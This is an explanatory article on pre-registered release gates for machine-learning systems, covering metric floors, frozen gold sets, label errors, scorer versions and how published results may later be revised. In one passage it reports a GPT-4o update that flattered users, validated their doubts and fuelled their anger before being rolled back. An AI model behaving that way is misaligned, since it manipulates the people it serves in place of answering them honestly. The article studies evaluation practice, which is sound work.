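# Pre-registered release gates: enforcing metric floors on a frozen gold set, and when a floor may be moved

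## What a release gate is and what it fixes in advance

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version of a system unless stated measurements meet stated values. Software teams run gates before shipping code, and machine-learning developers run them before releasing a newly trained model. Microsoft's *Use release gates to protect quality*, a guide for software teams, frames the decision as whether the application can go to production. Quality-assurance departments used to decide this manually, by checking against documents and guidelines. Microsoft advises teams to automate the checks because any manual step can delay a release.

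For a machine-learning system, the gate usually depends on a score. The team runs the candidate, the version proposed for release, on a gold set, which is a collection of reference examples with known right answers. It compares the score with a floor, the worst score that still allows a release. In a pre-registered gate, the team makes a dated record of the floor and everything else that affects the decision before anyone knows the result.

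The automatic blocking comes from software engineering. Under continuous integration, programmers merge their work into a shared repository at least once a day, and each merge triggers a build and a set of tests that pass or fail. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) applied this scheme to learned models, with conditions such as "the new model must be at least one point more accurate than the old one". The scheme suits models less well than ordinary code, which programmers can test against a specification. A model's behaviour depends on its training data and is hard to specify beforehand, as Breck, Cai and colleagues point out in *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist from Google. A test of a model therefore gives an estimate from a sample, with some sampling error.

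The practice of committing in advance comes from medicine. Drug developers gain from showing that their drugs work, and Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol for AI evaluations, recalls how that incentive led companies to bury evidence of side effects and ineffectiveness. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan ahead of time. AI developers face a similar temptation, since they can choose the benchmarks, comparisons and metrics that flatter their systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends preregistration in *Best Practice* (2026). That advice may not be widely followed. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning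 to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Blocking and reporting

A release gate stops a release when a metric on the gold set falls below its floor. A dashboard can show the same metric on the same gold set, but it leaves the release decision to whoever happens to read it. Google's TFX toolkit automates the gate. According to TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, one program marks a model as "blessed" if it meets preset criteria, and that mark signals a second program to push the model to production.

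Most working gates block a release on some results and only report others. NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* sorts benchmarks into critical, supporting and advisory tiers. A failure on a critical or supporting benchmark blocks the release, while advisory results appear in the printout but never affect the verdict. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) gives every metric one of three settings (observe, review or block). It also has a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked secrets or personal data, that block a release even if someone has set the metric to "observe" by mistake.

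*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case of measurement without blocking. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began rolling the update back three days after completing the launch. Its tests for malicious use could block a release, but its tests for hallucination and deception served mostly to track progress, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the other evaluations and the user trials looked good, so the company launched. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. A floor on the existing scores would not have caught this update, because those scores were fine and a gate covers only what is measured.

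A gate can also go back to being only a report if teams release despite a failure. The code-checking tool SonarQube now lists past releases that went out while the gate was failing. SonarSource's *Quality gate history* explains that it does so because a gate protects the code only when teams respect it.

### The five fixed elements

An example is a system that sorts medical messages into urgent and not urgent. Its gold set holds 2,000 messages. The 200 urgent ones form a slice, a named part of the gold set with its own score. The floors are 90% accuracy overall (1,800 correct) and 95% on the urgent slice (190 correct). The incumbent, the version now in use, sorts 1,842 messages correctly (92.1%), and the candidate sorts 1,816 correctly (90.8%).

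Before scoring the candidate, the team has five things to write down.

| Element | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Which quantity to compute | Share of messages sorted correctly, overall and among the urgent ones |
| Gold set | Which examples, with which labels | 2,000 messages, 200 urgent |
| Scorer | Which code, prompt or judging model turns outputs into a score | A program that compares the system's label with the gold label |
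| Floor | The worst score that still allows a release | 90% overall, 95% on the urgent slice |
| Decision rule | How scores become a pass or a fail | Both floors must hold, with a stated treatment of sampling error |

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) calls a similar bundle an "evaluation contract" and advises evaluators to freeze it before comparing models. Freezing a gold set means fixing its contents under a version number and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If a team leaves any element of the bundle open until the result is in, it can choose that element to reach the verdict it would like.

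If the metric isn't fixed in advance, a useless system can look adequate. One that answered "not urgent" to every message would be right 1,800 times out of 2,000 and would meet the overall floor exactly, while missing every urgent patient. One that always answered "urgent" would score 100% on the urgent slice and 10% overall. A team that chose its metric after seeing the results could quote whichever figure suited it. Breck and colleagues therefore advise developers to test against a very simple baseline. They also advise scoring important slices separately, because global accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by half. The score also depends on how repeated answers are combined, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. If a model gets an item right once in five tries, that item scores 1 if any success counts, 0 by majority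 vote and 0.2 as an average.

An open gold set does at least as much damage. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen datasets. By reporting only the right four datasets, a researcher could make 46% of the methods look like the best and put 77% in the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) tested a deliberately silly method that discarded the first quarter of every series before comparing the rest. It clearly beat the baseline on twenty hand-picked datasets. The paper adds that an outsider has essentially no way to know whether researchers picked a subset before or after seeing results. A dated record is meant to show which came first. In the messages example, the same kind of selection would look like routine cleanup. If a candidate got only 1,790 of 2,000 right, the team could discard twelve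 of its 210 errors as "ambiguous" and report 1,790 out of 1,988, just over 90%.

Changing the labels can alter a comparison between models, just as changing the examples can. Lu and colleagues took two models that extract relations between people, places and things from documents, and measured how much better each did within a sentence than across sentences. Under the original labels, this gap was larger for one model by 0.031, a statistically significant difference. Under corrected labels, the difference was −0.005, statistically a tie, although the models' predictions were the same. The models were retrained stand-ins for published systems, and Lu and colleagues class the finding as exploratory, so it is weak evidence about those systems.

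A release gate should also fix the scorer in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always judge outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, and should check any automatic judge against human judgements. The candidate clears the overall floor by 16 messages, so it would fail under a stricter scorer that rejected 17 of its accepted replies, perhaps for containing "probably urgent" where the format requires "urgent". The cut-off above which a model's confidence counts as a "yes" needs particular care. Of the thirteen reversals that Lu and colleagues recorded, ten came from changing how that cut-off was set and none from changing the scoring function. A team that tries several cut-offs on the gold set and keeps the best one is tuning its system on the test data, so it should fix the cut-off as part of the candidate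 before the scored run.

If the floor is still open when the results arrive, people can choose it to get the decision they want. At 90.8%, a manager who wants to ship will find 90% a sensible floor, and a colleague with doubts will prefer 91%. Both can give reasons, but neither number tests anything. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes adjusting thresholds after observing outcomes as a source of selection bias. According to the documentation for eval-harness, a package for testing AI applications, users should read the report before touching the threshold, because loosening it to turn a failed build green stops the gate from protecting anyone. Teams can set the floor from earlier experience. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports thresholds that the developers set from internal use before their four-week evaluation began, including a task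 success rate of at least 80%.

The decision rule is the easiest of the five to forget. Many systems give slightly different scores when developers retrain them with a different random seed, the number that starts the random parts of training. A rule that does not specify which run counts lets the team submit the luckiest one. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of a hundred raised it by 0.026. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so these figures do not carry over directly to accuracy. The effect shrinks as the dataset grows and practically vanishes by 5,000 examples. The paper regards it as real bias at around 1,900 examples, which is the median in that study and close to the size of the message set.

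A gate also needs a rule for missing results. NVIDIA's gate returns NO-GO if a required benchmark is absent, and INCONCLUSIVE if a blocking benchmark has too little data and none has failed. Without such a rule, a candidate could pass by default when nobody has scored it on the urgent slice.

One complete record is *Pre-Registration of Metrics (frozen before runs)* by 577 Industries, a company bidding for a government contract to modernise old software. It lists each metric with its threshold, fixes the random seed that generates the test cases, and defines a pass at the third and sixth months. Anyone who later changes a threshold, the seed or the test cases must do so in a tracked edit with a note.

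### Absolute floors, limits on the drop, and upper limits

The 90% in the example is an absolute floor, which doesn't depend on how earlier versions scored. A gate can also limit the drop from a reference version's score, usually the incumbent's. The largest drop allowed is the tolerance, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. Some gates require an improvement. For example, MLflow, a toolkit for managing machine-learning models, lets developers set a minimum improvement over a baseline.

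Either kind of limit, used alone, misses some declines. An absolute floor of 90% would let a system fall from 97% to 90.5% in one release. A tolerance of 1.5 points with no floor would let the message sorter fall from 92.1% to 90.8%, then to 89.5%, and keep falling as long as each drop stayed within the tolerance. Breck and colleagues therefore recommend loose fixed thresholds to catch slow decline over many versions and tighter comparisons with the previous version to catch sudden drops. eval-harness also advises using both, and never lets a failed run become the new reference.

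The same drop in points is also a larger relative loss when the starting score is lower. NVIDIA points out that losing one point is a relative loss of 1.25% from a score of 80%, but 10% from a score of 10%. Its sample policy adds a relative limit for benchmarks with low starting scores.

When a metric measures the rate of bad behaviour, such as leaked personal data or harmful replies, the gate sets an upper limit instead of a floor, and a candidate fails by exceeding it. The limit can be zero. For example, 577 Industries allows no differences between the new software's yes-or-no decisions and the old software's, except intentional corrections of known bugs, which it lists separately. Often the choice between a floor and an upper limit is only a matter of wording, since "at least 95% of urgent messages caught" and "at most 5% missed" set the same requirement.

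### The candidate at 90.8%

The candidate gave 1,816 correct answers, more than the 1,800 the overall floor requires. That total isn't enough to decide whether it may ship, because the urgent slice has its own limit of ten errors in 200 messages. The candidate made 184 errors, and anywhere from none to all of them could be in that slice.

The candidate scores 1.3 points lower than the incumbent, a loss of 26 messages. NVIDIA's sample policy would block that drop on a critical benchmark, where the tolerance is 1 point, but allow it on a supporting one, where the tolerance is 1.5 points. Nobody derived either tolerance for medical messages, and a team that chose between them after seeing the drop would be choosing whether the candidate passes.

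The count of 1,816 is 16 messages above the floor of 1,800. Another 2,000 messages from the same patients would have produced a somewhat different count, perhaps one below the floor. Whether 1,816 is enough depends on how much the count varies between samples and how much risk of a wrong pass the decision rule accepts. Calculating a confidence bound around the score takes both into account.

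## Building the gold set and freezing it

Any confidence bound around the candidate's 1,816 correct answers assumes that the 2,000 messages resemble those the system will sort in use and that their labels are right. The team has to ensure both before it freezes the gold set, because freezing preserves any wrong labels.

### Sampling and slices

The team starts by defining the population of messages the set should represent: whose they are, which clinics and months they come from, and what kinds count. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, assembled a real set much like the one in the example. It contains 2,000 text messages sent between January 2023 and November 2025 by patients in three states on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It excludes messages that dealt only with appointments, bills or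 repeat prescriptions. Physicians found a hazard in 165 of the messages (8.2%). If a system also receives billing questions in use, hazards will be rarer than in this set, and a larger share of its alarms will be false.

The team draws messages at random from the population. Invented messages differ from real ones, although they are easier to produce and avoid privacy problems. Basu and colleagues compared their set of real messages with 41 physician-scripted scenarios. Hazards made up 66% of the scripted scenarios. Colloquial language appeared in 20% of the scripted scenarios and 59% of the real messages.

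Random sampling yields few examples of rare events. If one message in a thousand reports an overdose, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two, which is too few to score. The team can search its archive for 100 more and make them a slice with its own floor, but it should leave them out of the overall score. If the candidate sorted 1,816 of the original 2,000 messages correctly and 70 of the added 100, combining them would give 1,886 out of 2,100, or 89.8%. The candidate would then fail the 90% floor only because the team had added so many overdose reports. A team that wants a single figure can weight each slice by its share of real traffic, so that overdoses count for a thousandth of the total.

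Slices also allow opposite errors to be measured separately. The Exam Room's *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate*, a tutorial for developers, uses the example of a customer-support assistant with 400 test questions, about 60 of which it should decline. Amazon's refusal metric averages over the whole set, so it would combine proper refusals and unhelpful ones in a single figure. The tutorial instead scores the two groups separately, with a floor on refusals among the 60 and an upper limit on refusals among the other 340.

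Filling a slice of hard cases with whatever current systems get wrong also collects mislabelled examples, because a wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels failed on 1,892 images. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of images overall. These shares imply that every classifier failed on about a fifth of all mislabelled images, compared with under 2% of correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images that every classifier failed on were useful hard cases, meaning correctly labelled pictures of a single object. For the message set, the team can instead choose hard cases by content, such as chest pain described in slang, and ask clinicians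 to label them afresh.

### Labelling and agreement

Several people label each message independently so that the label doesn't depend on who read it. In Basu and colleagues' study, three physicians read every message without seeing one another's labels or any system's prediction. The study used the majority label, and a senior physician chose the label when there was no majority. Three readers always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, so an arbiter is needed mainly for finer labels, such as the type of hazard.

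In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, a doctor and a psychologist rated 227 patient queries separately and resolved their differences at a meeting. Discussion brings out the reasons for a label, but the more senior or more insistent person may prevail. Voting avoids that problem but keeps any bias that most raters share, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Taking labels from existing records is cheaper. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), a language model reads the expert's reply to each patient message and places the message on a six-level urgency scale. The labels then contain any mistakes in the expert's reply, plus any the model makes.

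Raw agreement flatters the labellers when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree. The other term, p_e, is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their own rate of "urgent" labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two nurses label 200 messages:

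| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: urgent | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Nurse A: not urgent | 5 | 175 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 190 messages, so p_o is 0.95. Each calls 10% of messages urgent, so p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, handles three or more raters. The physicians in Basu and colleagues' study reached 0.82 on whether a message contained a hazard and 0.76 on the kind of hazard.

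In the same table, nurse B marked only 15 of nurse A's 20 urgent messages (75%) as urgent. If A's labels alone became the gold labels, a trained colleague would fall far short of the 95% floor for the urgent slice. A team that finds agreement this low should rewrite its labelling rules before going any further.

The team will probably have to rewrite its labelling rules more than once. Volkov and colleagues expected to settle theirs before they relabelled all of ImageNet's validation images. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first viewing. The annotators then went over the images again with the final rules and a language model's suggestions. In an earlier case study, annotators had accepted such suggestions in about half of the difficult cases where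 the model disagreed with them. A model's second opinion is therefore useful for finding mistakes but a poor way to decide the correct label, so annotators should give their own label before they see the model's.

### Label errors in well-known test sets

Even widely used test sets contain labelling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared the labels with a model's predictions and flagged suspicious ones. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or each of a random sample in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it. The workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets. Rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST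 (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches).

These figures are lower bounds, because the crowd workers never saw the unflagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found fault with 16%, and the estimate for ImageNet rose from 6% to nearly 20%. Part of that rise occurred because the experts also counted images in which both the given label and another one were valid. Without those images, their figures come to roughly 10%. Volkov and colleagues found about 12%. Their seven trained annotators accepted a label if its object was among those they marked.

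Tests made of written questions have similar faults. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times each, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the fixable ones, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which builds language models itself. They passed a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity in it, so the other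 1,832 did not necessarily have wrong answers.

Expert review before release does not guarantee sound tasks either. Three software experts checked each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole set. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. By then, the best models had reached 80.3% on its 731 public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the models must have passed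 broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the public set, in some cases because the tests check too little.

Many such audits target items that are likely to be mislabeled, so their hit rates are poor estimates of the error rate in a whole set. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which covers cybersecurity tests, confirmed wrong labels in 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked. It does not extend that rate to the full benchmarks, because those questions were selected for disagreement between models and labels. To estimate the error rate of its own gold set, a team needs a random audit, which can be small. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), simulated audits of a news dataset with 1.2% wrong labels typically stopped after fewer than 300 checks. For the message set, a fresh panel could relabel 300 messages chosen at random. Finding nine wrong labels would suggest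 an error rate of about 3%.

### What wrong labels do to a floor

If 3% of the 2,000 labels are wrong, a perfect system disagrees with those 60 labels and scores 1,940, or 97%. It fails a floor of 98%, which requires 1,960. To pass, a system has to match at least 20 of the wrong labels. A system that matched 40 of them and missorted ten correctly labelled messages would score 1,970, or 98.5%, and pass despite missorting 50 messages.

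Models do learn such mistakes, particularly when the same process produced the training and test labels. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Volkov and colleagues' results fit this pattern. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, beats the general-purpose GPT-5.4 by 14 points on images with a single label but trails it by ten on images whose original label was wrong. Over the full test set, though, Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors left the rankings essentially unchanged. So when few labels are wrong, the errors matter most for floors set close to the highest achievable score.

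The example's overall floor of 90% is seven points below 97%. If wrong labels are equally likely on the messages a system gets right and on those it gets wrong, a true accuracy of a and a label error rate of e give a measured score of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With e at 3%, a measured score of 90.8% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 93.4%. The margin is much smaller on the urgent slice, where eleven routine messages wrongly labelled urgent would limit a perfect system to 189 out of 200, one short of the floor.

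Ambiguous messages limit the accuracy a system can reach, even when nobody has made a mistake. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) explains this through the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. For each input, it equals one minus the probability of the most likely label, and these values are averaged across inputs. Suppose the set contains 100 vague messages of a kind that clinicians label urgent 60% of the time. The best possible system would match about 60 of those labels on average, which lowers its overall accuracy by two points.

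The team should decide what to do with such messages before the freeze, because any later correction creates a new version of the set. Basu and colleagues kept disputed messages and marked those the arbiter had settled, so that others can repeat the analysis without them. Zhai and colleagues set uncertain questions aside and noted the expertise needed to resolve each. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests keeping unanswerable questions and changing the gold answer to "N/A", which rewards a system for abstaining. A message sorter could abstain only if it had a third option, such as passing the message to a nurse.

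### Freezing and custody

To freeze the set, the team writes the messages, labels and slice names in a fixed order to a numbered version of the file and computes the file's hash with a standard function such as SHA-256. It stores the hash where people who can edit the file can't change it. Before each scored run, the gate computes the hash again and stops if it doesn't match the stored one. The Exam Room's sample run record lists the set's version, size and hash beside the model, the prompt version and a link to every answer. A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, but not that the labels are right or that developers haven't read the messages.

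It is harder to control who reads the gold set than who edits it. Developers who know the gold messages can tune the system to them, even without meaning to. A custodian outside the development team should hold the file, run each candidate and return the scores, while the developers work with a separate set. Basu and colleagues had 1,280 development messages. They used 570 to fit models and 710 to choose thresholds, and they froze the thresholds before the test run. The Exam Room keeps individual answers so that developers can trace a drop in scores to the questions behind it. This helps with repairs, but a gold message is no longer an unseen test once developers have studied it. The custodian can instead report scores by slice and send developers to similar messages in their own set. Even if developers see only the scores, the gold set becomes a less reliable test if they use it often enough.

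The team also has to remove the gold messages from the training data, along with near-copies and other messages from the same patients, who may describe the same illness in the same words. Splitting the data by patient does this most reliably. In Basu and colleagues' study, 41 of the 1,679 patients in the test set also had messages in the training set, and a separate analysis had no shared patients. The team has to remove the same messages from any store of past examples the system looks up while answering.

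Keeping a public test out of training data is much harder. OpenAI had one model question three others about SWE-bench Verified tasks over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identifier alone. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find and filter out test files. Canary strings work only if every developer who gathers training data looks for them.

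### Freezing the scorer

The scorer needs its own check before the team freezes it along with the set. Many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified were in the scoring. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. One set of tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. A team can catch such faults by running the scorer on answers known to be correct, written in several ways.

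When a language model does the judging, the team should also freeze the exact model version, the prompt, the rubric, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of document understanding, treats the choice of judge as a free parameter of the metric and asks users to report the judge and its provider with every score. Scores can vary even when the settings are frozen. The Exam Room recommends running an unchanged system five times to measure this variation, and uses a spread of 1.5 points as an example. Because a provider can withdraw a judging model, the team should keep the judge's verdicts, along with a batch of human-graded replies on which to test a replacement. Changing the judge creates a new version of the scorer, even if the old and new judges agree on most replies.

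### Secrecy and publication

Keeping a gold set secret helps prevent it from leaking into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking it for errors. The audits of ImageNet, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench were possible because outsiders could obtain the items. A private set with as many faulty items as SWE-bench Verified could lead to wrong release decisions for years. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail containing audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI, by contrast, responded to the leaks it found by investing in privately written tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise notes that private questions or answers reduce the risk of contamination.

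A team can keep the items private and still publish most of an audit trail. It can release the labelling rules, the kappa, the audited error rate, the size of each slice and the file's hash, and let an outside auditor read the messages under a confidentiality agreement. Once it retires the set, it can publish the file, if privacy law allows, and anyone can check it against the earlier hash. Basu and colleagues published their code but share the message text only with researchers who request it, under a data-use agreement that US health-privacy law requires. For a release gate, keeping the items private and using an outside auditor is the better default, because leaked items can raise a score without anyone noticing, and an auditor can still find bad labels in a private set by checking a random sample.

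## What a later change may alter once results are published

By the time an auditor finds bad labels in a frozen gold set, the team has usually published scores that depend on them. One such score is the incumbent's 92.1%, which means that one version of the message sorter agreed with one version of the labels on 1,842 of 2,000 messages, as one scorer counted them. Colleagues compare the candidate with that figure, and a clinic may have bought the system because of it. If the team edits the labels but keeps the set's old name, the next score will look comparable with 92.1% when it isn't.

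The team may still change things after publication, and often it should. How much a change may move depends on its kind.

| Change | What may move | What must stay the same | Earlier systems' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code clean-up | Only the code | Every stored answer and score | Still valid |
| New model or system version | Its own answers and scores | Gold set and scorer | Still valid |
| Scorer repair or new judging model | Scores | Messages, labels and stored answers | Regrade the stored answers |
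| Corrected label | That label, and the scores | Messages, scorer and stored answers | Regrade the stored answers |
| Reworded message, new prompt or longer time limit | Answers and scores | Everything the change doesn't name | Run the systems again |

Regrading applies the new labels or scorer to answers the systems have already given. It takes little work and adds no random variation, because the answers stay the same. If the team rewords a message, it has to run every earlier system again to get new answers. If it no longer has the stored answers, it also has to rerun the systems after correcting a label.

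### Exact reproduction and agreement within a tolerance

A clean-up, such as renaming functions or speeding up the scorer, should leave every result unchanged. The team can check this by running the new code on the stored answers and comparing each message's score with the stored one. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if the new code wrongly rejected 18 answers and wrongly accepted 18 others, the total would still be 1,816. If even one message scores differently, the team has to fix the code or declare a new scorer version.

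The team can fairly require exact agreement here because a program that compares two labels gives the same result every time. When a language model is the judge, the team can replay its stored verdicts exactly but may get different verdicts if it runs the model again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. If a step makes new calls to a hosted model, the team can only require agreement within a stated tolerance.

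That tolerance should come from repeated runs of an unchanged system. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, part of the documentation for a library of AI tests hosted by the UK government, advises users to treat differences within about two standard errors as noise. This is sensible for comparing two models but too loose for checking a reproduction. On the message set, two standard errors are 1.3 points, or 26 messages, which is the whole gap between the incumbent and the candidate. Most of that standard error comes from which messages were sampled, and a repeat run uses the same messages.

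### A release that changed no score

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested whether language models admit ignorance, using 3,000 questions about subjects such as invented people, events after a model's training, and figures blacked out of a document. They collected the answers between 2 and 5 August 2026 and analysed 14 models. They completed the remaining release checks later without changing any question, gold answer, prompt, response or score, or querying any model again. A fingerprint of the original run covers the dataset, prompts, models, settings and source code. A second fingerprint ties the released files to the first fingerprint, so nobody can swap in a different run unnoticed.

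After sealing the run, Şenol and colleagues tested their automatic scorer. Two people classified 560 of the stored answers without knowing which model had written them or how the scorer had classified them. The scorer understated how often models held back from a firm answer, by about 14 percentage points on average, and the size of the error differed between the Claude models and the rest. The researchers published these errors alongside the scores, which they did not change. In their view, a revised scorer would need a fresh set of human-classified answers, because they had already used the 560 to find the original scorer's errors.

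Another change in the same study did move scores. One of the study's three component scores measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. An earlier definition included refusals, and the new one counts only substantive answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the switch lowered one model's component score by 0.225 and raised another's by 0.145. Şenol and colleagues therefore forbid anyone to pool or compare values from the two definitions. They finished the reanalysis under the new definition on 6 August, the day after the last answers came in, so the timing doesn't rule out that the results influenced their choice. Still, they argue soundly that confidence stated after a refusal can't be the probability that an answer is right, because there is no answer.

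### New versions and earlier systems

A team can't update old scores by adding a constant, because fixing a scorer helps some systems far more than others. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a leaderboard that included 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Its scorer accepted an answer only in a prescribed closing sentence and failed to read many sets, matrices and percentages. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced the scorer and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. The average score on these problems rose by 4.66 points, but Qwen models more than doubled their scores and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs. Some models climbed 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard. If Hugging Face had applied the new scorer only to new submissions, a new model could have overtaken an equally good older one.

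All the faults Hugging Face lists made the old scorer reject correct answers. A more lenient scorer can accept wrong ones, so a team that repairs its scorer should also test it on answers known to be wrong.

Readers can use version numbers to see which scores are comparable. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* assigns each of the library's more than 200 tests a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up whenever a change could make the same model's results non-comparable. The policy lists bug fixes that affect results, changes to scoring, data or prompts, and parameter changes that influence a model's behaviour. The letter advances when a change affects only how users call the test, such as renaming a setting. Every new version also needs a changelog entry. According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, results are comparable when their logs show the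 same number.

The library has a separate version number, which can mislead. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes scorer fixes as patches, the smallest kind of library update, even though such a fix can make a test's old and new scores non-comparable. A reader should therefore check the version of the test. The International Network's guidance uses "patch" for bug fixes in general, whereas Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, a scheme for maintaining tests of AI agents, uses it for changes that don't meaningfully affect scores. A scorer bug fix that meaningfully changes scores is therefore a patch under the first definition but not the second. For a release gate, the effect on scores is the safer criterion, and the team can measure it by regrading stored answers.

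Terminal-Bench handles each kind of change with the least work that is adequate. Maintainers reuse old results after a patch, regrade saved outputs after a change to the scoring program alone (provided that it runs separately from the agent), and rerun the agents after a significant change to their working environment. The largest change to any task determines how much the set's version number rises, and each leaderboard covers one version. Ryan Marten, who wrote the proposal, wants frequent updates because known bugs otherwise remain until everyone abandons the test. A team running a release gate has reason to update more slowly, because whoever decides when to apply a correction can help or harm a candidate awaiting its verdict. The team can avoid this by collecting corrections and issuing them together between candidates.

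If a metric's definition changes, the reported results should show it. lrdbench's *Release Candidate Freeze Review*, written for a small benchmark of statistical estimators, allows new metrics after the freeze but prohibits redefining existing ones. If the message team decided to count "probably urgent" as correct, it should call the result something other than "accuracy", or at least report the scorer's version with it.

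When two systems were scored on different versions of a test, the team can compare them fairly by running the old system on the new version or the new system on the old one. Inspect Evals shows both options with illustrative scores on MLE-bench, whose time limit had been raised. GPT-4o scores 90.9% under the old limit and GPT-5 scores 95.5% under the new one, an apparent gap of 4.6 points. The gap is 3.5 points with both models under the new limit and 3.1 with both under the old. The standard errors in the example range from about 4 to 7 points, so none of these gaps is firm evidence that GPT-5 is better. For the message sorter, rerunning the incumbent on the new version is usually better, because the team will judge later candidates on that version too.

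### Keeping the old result on record

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, and records its corrections by date. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it found faults that affected scores on two problems in the hardest tier. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and credited five model configurations. The other was in the problem statement, so models had to attempt a corrected version. Epoch reran only the models that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of them solved it. This saved computing time, and a model below 10% probably wouldn't have solved the problem, but it gave only the stronger models a chance to gain. A release gate should give every system in the comparison the same chance.

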